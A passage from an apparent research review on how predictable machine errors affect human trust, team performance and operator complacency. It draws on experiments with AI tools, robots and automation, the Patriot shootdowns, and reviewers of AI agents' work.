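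The more recent *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Language models and similar systems often fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at ones that people find hard, and the experiment tested whether this puts people off. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

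The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams mattered much less. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

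Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would make the tool seem less predictable and so reduce its use. They now suggest separating whether a tool's pattern of errors matches what people expected from how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without hesitation. Their experiment varied how surprising the errors were, but both patterns were about equally easy to spot, so it did not vary how easily people could learn to foresee the errors.

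The bids were also an insensitive measure. If people expected the same success rate for themselves, seeing five failures instead of one should have reduced the value of an attempt by about 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The error pattern could therefore have had an effect too small to detect. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI was to them more than failures on hard diagrams did. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams also bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones.

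As a next step, Anthis and colleagues propose making some errors hard to foresee, for example by tying them to unusual characters in the labels or by distributing them at random. They expect this to reduce reliance more than surprising errors do. Average bids could hide the effect, because predictability could change when people rely on the tool without changing how much they rely on it overall. If the tool succeeds on 70% of diagrams, someone who can't tell which ones should bid 35 cents for every attempt, ignoring effort and risk. Someone who can tell should bid nearly 50 cents for the 70% that will succeed and nothing for the rest, which also averages about 35 cents.

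### An experiment that would decide the question

The evidence so far supports the claim that people trust a reasonably reliable machine more when its errors are regular enough to work around, and that an error they expect reduces trust less than one that surprises them. How competent the machine seems probably matters more than how predictable it is. We can't tell from the missile game whether predictability helps a machine that is usually wrong, and no experiment here separates the effect of predicting the machine's behaviour from the effect of being able to act on the prediction.

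An experiment with a simulated rescue robot could separate them. The robot would search 100 rooms and fail in 30 of them. For half of the participants, it would fail in exactly the 30 rooms that contained smoke. For the other half, 30 rooms would also contain smoke, but the robot would fail in 30 rooms chosen at random. Within each half, some participants could search a room themselves whenever they expected the robot to fail, while the rest could only send the robot in and watch.

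Before each room, everyone would estimate the robot's chance of success and rate how much they trusted it with that room. The estimates would show whether they had learned the pattern. At the end, they would rate their overall trust. Both trust ratings are necessary because someone who learns the pattern may trust the robot completely in clear rooms and not at all in smoky ones, so her trust would be better calibrated but no higher on average.

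Among participants who can only watch, the robot's results would be the same whether or not its failures were regular. If those who saw regular failures still reported more overall trust, predictability would raise trust by itself, as the view that trust is confident reliance implies. If regular failures raised trust only among participants who could step in, people would be valuing predictable errors because they can act on them.

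This would take many more people than the missile game did. The researchers would need roughly 200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the contrast if regular failures raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations (about half the size of Daronnat and colleagues' effect) in one condition and not at all in the other. They should also repeat the experiment with robots that succeed in 50% and 90% of rooms. The 50% robot would be poor, but probably not so poor that everyone gave up on it, as the players seem to have done with the agents that hit 30% of the missiles.

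## Does predictability help the team do the task better?

Suppose an operator has to name the type of damage in 100 photographs of bridge joints, and nobody will know whether she was right until engineers take the joints apart. Without help, she has an 80% chance of being right about each photograph. She can use one of two machines, which each get 70 of the 100 right. One, the night-blind machine, is right about every photograph taken by day and wrong about all 30 taken at night. The other, the erratic machine, also gets 30 wrong, but nothing in a photograph shows whether the machine will get it wrong.

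She can leave the day photographs to the night-blind machine and handle the night ones herself. Together they get 70 + 24 = 94 right. With the erratic machine, the best she can do is work alone and get 80. Comparing answers wouldn't help if their mistakes are independent, because she would be right and the machine wrong on 24 photographs, and the reverse on 14, so she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree. The erratic machine would need to be 94% accurate to be as useful as the night-blind one is at 70%.

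Operators often learn a pattern only in part. Let *h* be the share of the machine's failures that she takes over, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she takes over needlessly. The team's score is then

70 + 24*h* − 14*f*

If she never takes over needlessly, she needs to recognise only about 42% of the failures to do better than she would alone. With the erratic machine, *h* and *f* are equal on average whatever she does, so the score can't rise above 80. Learning the night-blind machine's pattern wouldn't help her if she got every night photograph wrong too.

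Daronnat and colleagues found a similar benefit in a missile game, where players hit more missiles with the reliable agent whose errors were regular. But a constant aiming error is easy to notice, and many machines fail in less obvious ways.

### Learning where a machine fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game about a factory assembly line to study how people learn about a machine's failures. A system called Marvin recommended whether each passing object was defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for using the button. Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

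The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so players couldn't learn to do the job themselves. They could only learn Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only about halfway through the game that colour didn't matter.

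Players learned simple boundaries more easily, scoring higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall as the objects gained more features. However, adding a feature to a single combination raised scores, even though it made the boundary longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

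Randomness in Marvin's failures was harmful mainly when it affected both the objects that fitted the pattern and those that didn't. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted and on no others, the share of players who chose correctly still rose towards 100%. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed near 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of this. Accepting a recommendation about an object outside the pattern earned 4 cents if Marvin never failed on such objects, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) if it failed on 15% of them. Players in the second case therefore had little to gain from learning the pattern, and they sometimes lost 16 cents by following it correctly.

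The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 players in each condition, to remove careless ones. Some of the excluded players may have tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results probably overstate how easily people learn one.

Few later experiments have tested this directly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors paper, still describes little earlier research comparing patterns of AI errors. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied operators' mental models in teams of three and report that the team's joint work suffered when two of the agents had incompatible models. So in larger teams, it may not be enough for the operator to understand each machine separately.

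### Updates that move the errors

An update to a machine can make an operator's knowledge of its errors outdated. In another 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make a machine more accurate but worsen the team's performance, because the new version failed in cases where people had learned to rely on the old one.

Two possible updates to the night-blind machine show how this happens. Each raises its score from 70 to 80:

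| Version | Machine alone | Team with old habits | Team after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: fails on all 30 night photographs | 70 | 94 | – |
| Update A: fails on 20 of the same night photographs | 80 | 94 | 96 |
| Update B: fails on 20 day photographs of wet joints | 80 | 74 | 96 |

After update B, an operator who still takes only the night photographs gets 24 of them right, while the machine gets 50 of the 70 day photographs right. The team now does worse than she would alone. Compared with the original, the team eventually gets 2 more right answers per hundred photographs if she relearns, but 20 fewer per hundred while she works in the old way. After relearning, it would take 1,000 photographs to make up for one hundred handled in the old way. She may also be slow to notice the problem, because nobody checks the answers until the engineers get to work.

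Bansal and colleagues measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. This is 100% for update A and 50 out of 70, or 71%, for update B. Developers can penalise new errors during training, although this may make the machine less accurate. Compatibility matters less if most operators are new and have no habits to unlearn. Developers of language models, who often replace one version with another, face the same choice between compatibility and accuracy.

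### Partners that people can predict or control

Knowing where a machine fails helps when the work consists of separate cases. Partners who share a workspace also need to know which job the other will do next. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) studied this using a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it.

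They trained an AI chef by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. The AI earned a shared reward for every dish the team delivered, plus private rewards for three of its own actions. Its total reward at each step was

*r* + *ω*₁ × (dish delivered) + *ω*₂ × (onion in pot) + *ω*₃ × (dish plated)

where *r* is the shared reward and the bracketed terms are 1 if the AI has just done that action and 0 otherwise. The software drew new weights *ω* at random for every training round and gave them to the AI as part of its input. The AI therefore learned to behave differently under different weights, and people could later steer it by setting them. A weight of 1 encouraged an action and a weight of −1 discouraged it.

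In the first experiment, 59 people played both with this AI, its weights all set to 0, and with an AI trained by the standard method of playing with copies of itself. Teams with the new AI delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens. Players couldn't see or change any settings, so this tested the training method rather than predictability.

The second experiment, with 116 people, compared three versions of the AI. Players chose the controllable partner's settings before each round. They could see the fixed partner's settings but not change them, and they had no information about the hidden partner's. After every round, they rated their partner on a scale that the researchers divided into 21 steps. The following figures show how much higher the ratings were than for the hidden partner, after adjusting for the number of dishes delivered:

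| Rating | Fixed partner | Controllable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Showing people the AI's settings made it seem more predictable, but not clearly more effective or enjoyable to work with. Letting them choose the settings improved all three ratings. McDonald and Gonzalez also compared the two partners with visible settings, adjusting for how closely each seemed to follow its settings. After this adjustment, the two were equally predictable, but players still rated the one they could control as more effective and enjoyable. The advantage seems to come from being able to direct a partner, which Klein and colleagues treat as a requirement of joint work separate from predictability.

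These ratings measure what people liked, not whether predictability helped them deliver more dishes. The settings players chose for the final round suggest that predictability may even have led them to deliver fewer. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as evidence that people value predictability, because an AI that specialises is easier to plan around.

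There are other explanations. Players may not have known which of the nine combinations of settings scored best, because they had only three rounds per kitchen to try them. They may also have wanted to keep one of the jobs for themselves. In a kitchen where the AI had to do every job on the list, most players sensibly encouraged them all.

### Reported confidence

The erratic machine would be much more useful if it reported low confidence on the photographs it was about to get wrong. If it flagged exactly those 30, the operator could take them over and the team would again score 94. Imperfect flags can help too. If the machine flagged 20 of its failures and 10 of its correct answers, the team would score 84. But if it flagged only 6 failures and she trusted it on everything else, the team would score about 75, which is less than she would score alone.

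A machine's reported confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, so that answers reported with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make failures foreseeable. If the erratic machine reported 70% confidence on every photograph, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator still wouldn't know which photographs to take over. The reported confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

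Many image classifiers report high confidence even for kinds of objects that were not in their training data. A model trained only on cats and dogs may label a squirrel as a cat with high confidence, because its design assumes that every picture belongs to a category it was trained on. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, cite earlier work in which people performed better and decided faster with models whose reported confidence was calibrated. People performed worst with models that were often wrong but reported high confidence, and trusted these models least.

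In their own experiment, published in 2025, 130 people corrected a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each screen displayed 15 pictures for 18 seconds, and the model always got five wrong. A yellow border marked all five as low-confidence. The errors were on cats and dogs for half of the participants and on other small mammals, which the participants knew the model couldn't identify, for the rest.

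Participants who saw errors on other mammals had an obvious rule for when the model would fail. They rated their understanding of the model higher and corrected its errors slightly faster, in 9.1 seconds on average compared with 9.6. But they corrected fewer errors, 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have paid less attention, but also say that such a small difference could be due to chance. The yellow borders already identified every error, so knowing the rule could not help much.

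The flags didn't save everyone time. One participant noticed that only the low-confidence pictures were wrong, but "ended up checking all the pictures anyway", which was a reasonable precaution with just five screens.

People can also stop noticing reported confidence if a machine always displays it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, looked for a way to show it only when it would help. Participants transcribed distorted text from 60 images and could hand any image to an AI that succeeded on about half of them. Among 151 participants, those who saw the AI's reported confidence on fewer images, chosen at random, were worse at deciding which images to hand over.

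Another 52 people used a version that predicted whether showing its confidence figure would help. It estimated how likely the person was to hand over the image with and without seeing the figure, and compared both estimates with the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of reading an image correctly, and the person has a 50% chance of handing it over without the figure and an 85% chance with it. Showing the figure narrows the gap between the person's chance of handing it over and the AI's chance of success from 40 percentage points to 5. People's decisions stayed about equally good when this version showed them fewer figures. However, Fukuchi and Yamada recruited this group separately, so differences between the participants may account for some of the benefit.

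In a pilot, a simple confidence score guided people better than an estimated probability of success. The researchers think this was because nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 100%. Designers therefore need to test both whether reported confidence is accurate and how people use it.

### Predictable and legible motion

When a robot moves, its partner may need to foresee its path or its destination. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that these needs can conflict. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

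Their mathematical account assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. Let *C* be the cost of a path. The most predictable path to a goal is simply the one with the lowest *C*. For a reaching movement *ξ*(*t*), Dragan and her co-authors later used

*C* = ½ ∫ *ξ*′(*t*)² *dt*

which penalises detours and bursts of speed.

To measure legibility, they model an observer who has watched the robot move from its start *S* to a point *Q*. The probability she gives to a goal *G* is proportional to

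*P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*(*S* to *Q*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

Here *P*(*G*) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, *C*(*S* to *Q*) is the cost of the path so far, and *V* is the lowest possible cost of getting from a point to the goal. A goal therefore becomes more likely if the path so far would be an efficient way to begin a trip there. The legibility of the whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G*\*:

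Legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) *dt* / ∫ *f*(*t*) *dt*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start, when the observer has most to gain from knowing the goal.

Suppose a robot hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups. Both cups are 40 cm ahead of it, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. A direct reach follows a straight line of 41 cm. A wide reach swings out 15 cm to the right by the halfway point and then comes back in, for a total of 46 cm. We can take path length as the cost, an option that *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions, and measure it in units of 10 cm. If both cups seem equally likely at first, the observer gives the right-hand cup these probabilities:

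| Distance forward | Direct reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 20 cm | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 30 cm | 0.73 | 0.81 |

If we weight the three rows 3, 2 and 1, legibility is 0.59 for the direct reach and 0.69 for the wide one. But an observer who already knew the goal would expect the direct reach, and might wonder why the hand was swinging out.

Under the formula, the probability keeps rising as the motion becomes more exaggerated. A hand that swung 40 cm to the right would raise the halfway probability to 0.86, but a real observer might think it was reaching for something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how surprising a path could be. In its tests with novices, legibility increased within the limit, but beyond it the motion confused people and made them less confident about the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human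 Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot can also reveal its goal and still move unpredictably, for example by jittering or suddenly changing its plan.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared predictable motion, legible motion and "functional" motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but may take a strange route. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot, and each worked with all three kinds of motion. While the robot reached for one of several coloured cups, the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for and gather the matching ingredients.

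The main test was an order in which two possible cups stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Fifteen also finished the order sooner, but the average reduction in total time was not statistically significant. Some people inferred the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had gained.

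When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage, because a direct reach was already clear enough. One participant noticed that the robot always took the cups in the same order, so he knew the goal in advance and needed almost no time to identify the cup, even with functional motion.

Two features of the experiment favour legible motion. The researchers made every movement take the same time, so the longer legible paths took no extra time, though they might in ordinary work. They also chose the least legible functional paths from a small set, so functional motion probably did worse than it usually would.

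The tea makers rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the direct motion, even though the direct motion was more efficient. To find out why, Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to guess the cup. These viewers chose the direct motion as closer to what they expected about 70% of the time. The tea makers had apparently come to see the motion that was easier to work with as the natural one. People who rate a robot as predictable may therefore mean only that it is easy to work with.

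Trust ratings for predictable and legible motion didn't differ significantly in this experiment. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other work in which legible motion improved trust, comfort and perceived safety.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to robots that help a person steer and have no goal of their own. It proposes that such a robot should move in a way that reveals its guess about the person's goal, and take more or less control depending on how confident it is in that guess. The person can then correct a wrong guess before the robot has acted on it much.

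### Which kind of predictability suits which task

The kind of predictability that helps depends on what the operator has to decide:

| Her decision | What she needs to foresee | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to leave to the machine | Where it will fail | A simple and stable error boundary, or reported confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones |
| How to prepare for what the machine is about to do | Its goal | Legible motion, if the goal is ambiguous |
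| How to work close to a machine whose goal she knows | Its path | Direct, predictable motion |
| How to divide up the work for the next hour | Which jobs it will do | Visible settings, preferably ones she can change |

The case for a learnable error boundary is the strongest, because the benefit follows from simple arithmetic once the operator knows the pattern of the machine's errors and handles those cases better than the machine does. Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can learn simple patterns, at least in a game where they have nothing else to do. The evidence for legible motion is narrower. Legible motion helped people start their part of the job sooner, but didn't clearly help them finish sooner.

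Predicting a machine's mistakes matters less when its work is easy to check. Suppose a programmer has tests that catch every mistake an AI makes. She can run them on all 100 pieces of its code and rewrite the 30 that fail, so she would score 94 with the erratic machine as well. The bridge inspector can't do this, because the only way to check an answer is to take the joint apart.

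## Does a predictable machine make its operator less watchful?

The main objection to making machines predictable is that people come to trust a machine that consistently behaves well and stop checking it, so nobody is watching when it fails. For example, a programmer whose AI has written code that passed its tests every day for three months may start skipping the tests when she is busy. On most days she will lose nothing, but the tests can't catch the AI's mistakes if she doesn't run them.

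Researchers call this loss of watchfulness complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to treat a machine's signal as a substitute for looking at other evidence. Operators may then overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or act on a false alarm that their other instruments contradict.

### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of process plants and cockpits automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. Citing early studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

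Operators also seldom find a failure when they check. If a machine fails once in 1,000 jobs and each check takes two minutes, an operator who checks every job will spend about 33 hours for each failure she finds.

The operator may also lose the ability to step in. Bainbridge noted that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that people remember their knowledge of a process better if they use it often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so. She is also likely to be less skilled than usual, even though an emergency requires more skill. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

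More recent work supports parts of this account. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that people cannot sustain perfect attention. But their lapses may do little harm. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports that people's mental lapses became more frequent over time, but that this and other changes partly cancelled out and had only modest effects on their responses.

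Loss of skill seems to take longer than a laboratory session. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) found no significant drop in performance when people took back a task after ten minutes of automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covered a period of months at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

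### The flight-simulation experiments

The 1992 report also describes an experiment on complacency. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, transferred fuel between tanks to keep the level constant, and supervised software that monitored four gauges.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, at irregular intervals, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually the software turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the software wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

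For the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the researchers switched the software off for the last two blocks.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did significantly better in every later one. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the average rates were 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group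 improved but did not catch up.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who first encounter a device in one context, and keep encountering it in the same form, may settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it. They have less chance to do so when a machine's performance keeps changing.

However, the constant group did equally badly whether the software missed two or seven of the sixteen faults in each block. Missing seven is a poor record, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. This comparison is weak, because each half of the group probably had only about six people. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues did find that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, although still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

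The software was also predictable only in a limited sense. A participant in the constant group could learn that it would miss about two faults in the next ten minutes, but not which ones or when. Even the variable group's software followed a perfectly regular pattern of good and bad blocks. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a steady failure rate, not of failures that operators can foresee.

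### Complacency or a sensible use of time

The full paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), adds a test in which participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So the people in the first experiment could probably watch the gauges, but gave their attention to the joystick and the fuel instead.

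Moving attention to other work is sensible if the other work improves. In the first experiment, the two groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the other work apparently didn't improve. This is good evidence that the constant group was complacent. But a small improvement would have been hard to detect among 24 people. In a companion experiment, fuel management scores varied so much that the researchers could not confirm an apparent benefit.

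*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring with a calculated optimum. According to the model, participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others did. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient. In the model, the best monitoring strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. This surprising result may depend on the penalties the researchers assigned to looking and to missing a fault.

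It is also unclear whether reliable machines make people's minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA in which 16 staff volunteers supervised an automated system at different levels of reliability. Mind wandering reduced their engagement with the task but did not depend on the system's reliability. However, 16 people could easily be too few to reveal a link between reliability and mind wandering.

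In 2007 Bailey and Scerbo found that people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively. This is some direct evidence that trust reduces watchfulness, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who miss a machine's failures have fewer reasons to distrust it.

### Would a less reliable machine keep people alert?

If a steady machine makes people complacent, a designer might consider letting it fail more often. The averages from the flight simulation show why this is a bad bargain. The following table assumes that those detection rates would hold at both levels of reliability:

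| Faults the software catches, out of 16 | Operator's detection rate | Faults the operator catches | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33% | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| 14 | 82% | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 33% | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 82% | 5.7 | 14.7 |

An alert operator with worse software performs only as well as a complacent operator with better software, and she works much harder. The best result comes from keeping the better software and keeping the operator alert in some other way.

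Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload, and the team did worse than it would have without the computer. She instead recommended short periods of manual control on each shift, or practice on a simulator. Another option is to insert harmless test faults, as airport security services do when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

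Daronnat and colleagues cite *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) as evidence that agents that make some errors can help a team by making complacency less likely. In that study, 4,000 people played a game in networks of 20, and each player had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. Some networks also included three software agents. Adding centrally placed agents that made a small number of random choices shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6%.

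The random choices helped for a different reason. A group can get stuck when every player has made the best choice given their neighbours' colours, but some neighbouring colours still clash. A random change can force people to try something else, and Shirado and Christakis found that the agents' random choices also changed how people played with one another. The study shows that some randomness can help a group solve a problem, but it doesn't tell us whether randomness makes operators more watchful, because nobody had to supervise the agents or catch their mistakes.

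The missile game described earlier can't settle the question either. Daronnat and colleagues let only the player fire, partly to discourage complacency, so the player had a reason to watch every shot. They also warn that people might become complacent if they worked with the agents for longer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Writers on trust in automation often use these incidents as examples of people trusting a machine too much.

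A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this classification were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

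In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found problems with aircraft identification and communication between units. It reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were "trained to trust the system's software".

The crews' complacency is an inference, because nobody had measured their trust in the automation. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the incidents, thought that uncritical trust had contributed to them. But a crew with a minute to decide, poor communications and instructions to rely on the software might fire even if they had doubts. And the crew that shot down the Tornado can't have grown careless over months of successful combat, because the war was only a few days old.

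The Patriot incidents fit automation bias better than a gradual decline in checking. Crews acted on a false warning when they had little other information. They might have held fire if they had known that the software tended to mistake descending aircraft for missiles, but only if they had also had a way to identify the target.

### When an operator can foresee the failures

Defenders of predictability can reply that the danger comes from machines that seem equally reliable in all conditions. Participants in the flight simulation had no reason to check the gauges at one time rather than another. For example, if the software had missed faults only while the fuel pumps were running, a participant who knew this could have watched the gauges at those times and concentrated on the joystick otherwise.

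This reply fits what Bainbridge says about design. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than hide a growing fault, as the autopilot did with ice on the wings. She also thought if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if another method is more efficient.

No one has tested whether foreseeable failures would have kept people alert in the simulation. Harris and colleagues' experiment with pictures of cats and dogs casts some doubt on this, because participants who knew where the model would fail corrected no more of its errors than the others did. This evidence is weak, since borders marked every error anyway.

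The reply also has to allow for checking less, since checking everything is often a waste of time. Suppose an editor reviews documents written by an AI. Each check takes two minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and each error that gets past her costs 100 minutes to repair later. Checking a document pays if its chance of containing an error is above

2 / (0.9 × 100) ≈ 2.2%

If 10 documents in 1,000 contain an error, checking all 1,000 takes 2,000 minutes and saves 900. The operator should therefore check none of them, and calling her complacent for it would be wrong.

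Now suppose she learns that eight of the ten errors occur in the 100 documents that contain tables. If she checks only those, a tenth of the documents, she will catch about seven of the errors. Checking them takes 200 minutes and saves 720.

She may never look at the other 900. If an update caused errors in 5% of them, she would miss all 45. She can guard against this by also checking 50 of the 900 at random, which takes 100 minutes and gives her a 90% chance of catching at least one of the new errors. Operators can therefore use a foreseeable pattern of failures to decide where to check most, as long as they still check some of the other cases.

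Without such checks, people may be slow to notice that a machine has changed. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, people judged whether an aid had begun to fail as its performance quietly declined. When the aid started at 90% reliability, its performance had to drop further before they reported a failure than in the comparison condition. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* found that an aid's initial reliability affected people's trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance.

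Trust fell in both groups in that feedback study, so experience with a machine doesn't always increase trust in it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. Some operators therefore check the machine too much, and showing them where it is reliable could save them effort without making them complacent.

### People who review the work of AI and robots

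For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI also reported thinking less critically, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and did not establish how many errors they missed. Some of them may have been right to give the AI's work little thought.

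In a laboratory study at the Technical University of Berlin, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards. According to the robotics news site Robohub, people who worked with the robot paid less attention. On the boards where the robot missed a defect, they found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The people working with the robot still searched almost the whole surface of each board, so they seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. A log of which pages or images a reviewer has opened would not show this kind of inattention.

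People who supervise AI agents may also change how they check the agents' work rather than stop checking it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when the agent was likely to go wrong, as the defenders of predictability would expect, or they may have given it harder tasks that needed more correction. The figures don't show how many mistakes either group overlooked.

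### Telling the two explanations apart

Suppose two groups of bridge inspectors each review an AI's answers about 1,000 photographs, 300 of them taken at night. Each group's AI makes 50 mistakes. One AI makes all of them on night photographs, and the experimenter tells its inspectors so, while the other makes them at random. The experimenter pays inspectors for each mistake they find and charges them for each photograph they examine closely, so the experimenter can calculate which checks are worth making.

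If steady behaviour itself makes people less watchful, inspectors in both groups should find a smaller share of the mistakes as the work goes on, including those on night photographs. If people become less watchful because the machine seems equally reliable everywhere, the group that knows about the night photographs should keep finding the mistakes there, while the other group gets worse at finding them.

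Near the end, the experimenter would add a few mistakes on day photographs for both groups. If the inspectors who had learned to watch the night photographs missed more of these than the others, knowing the pattern would have shifted their attention without making them more watchful overall. Designers would then have to weigh the familiar failures this knowledge helps people catch against the new ones it leads them to miss.

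## Can AI agents that use judgement be predictable enough to trust?

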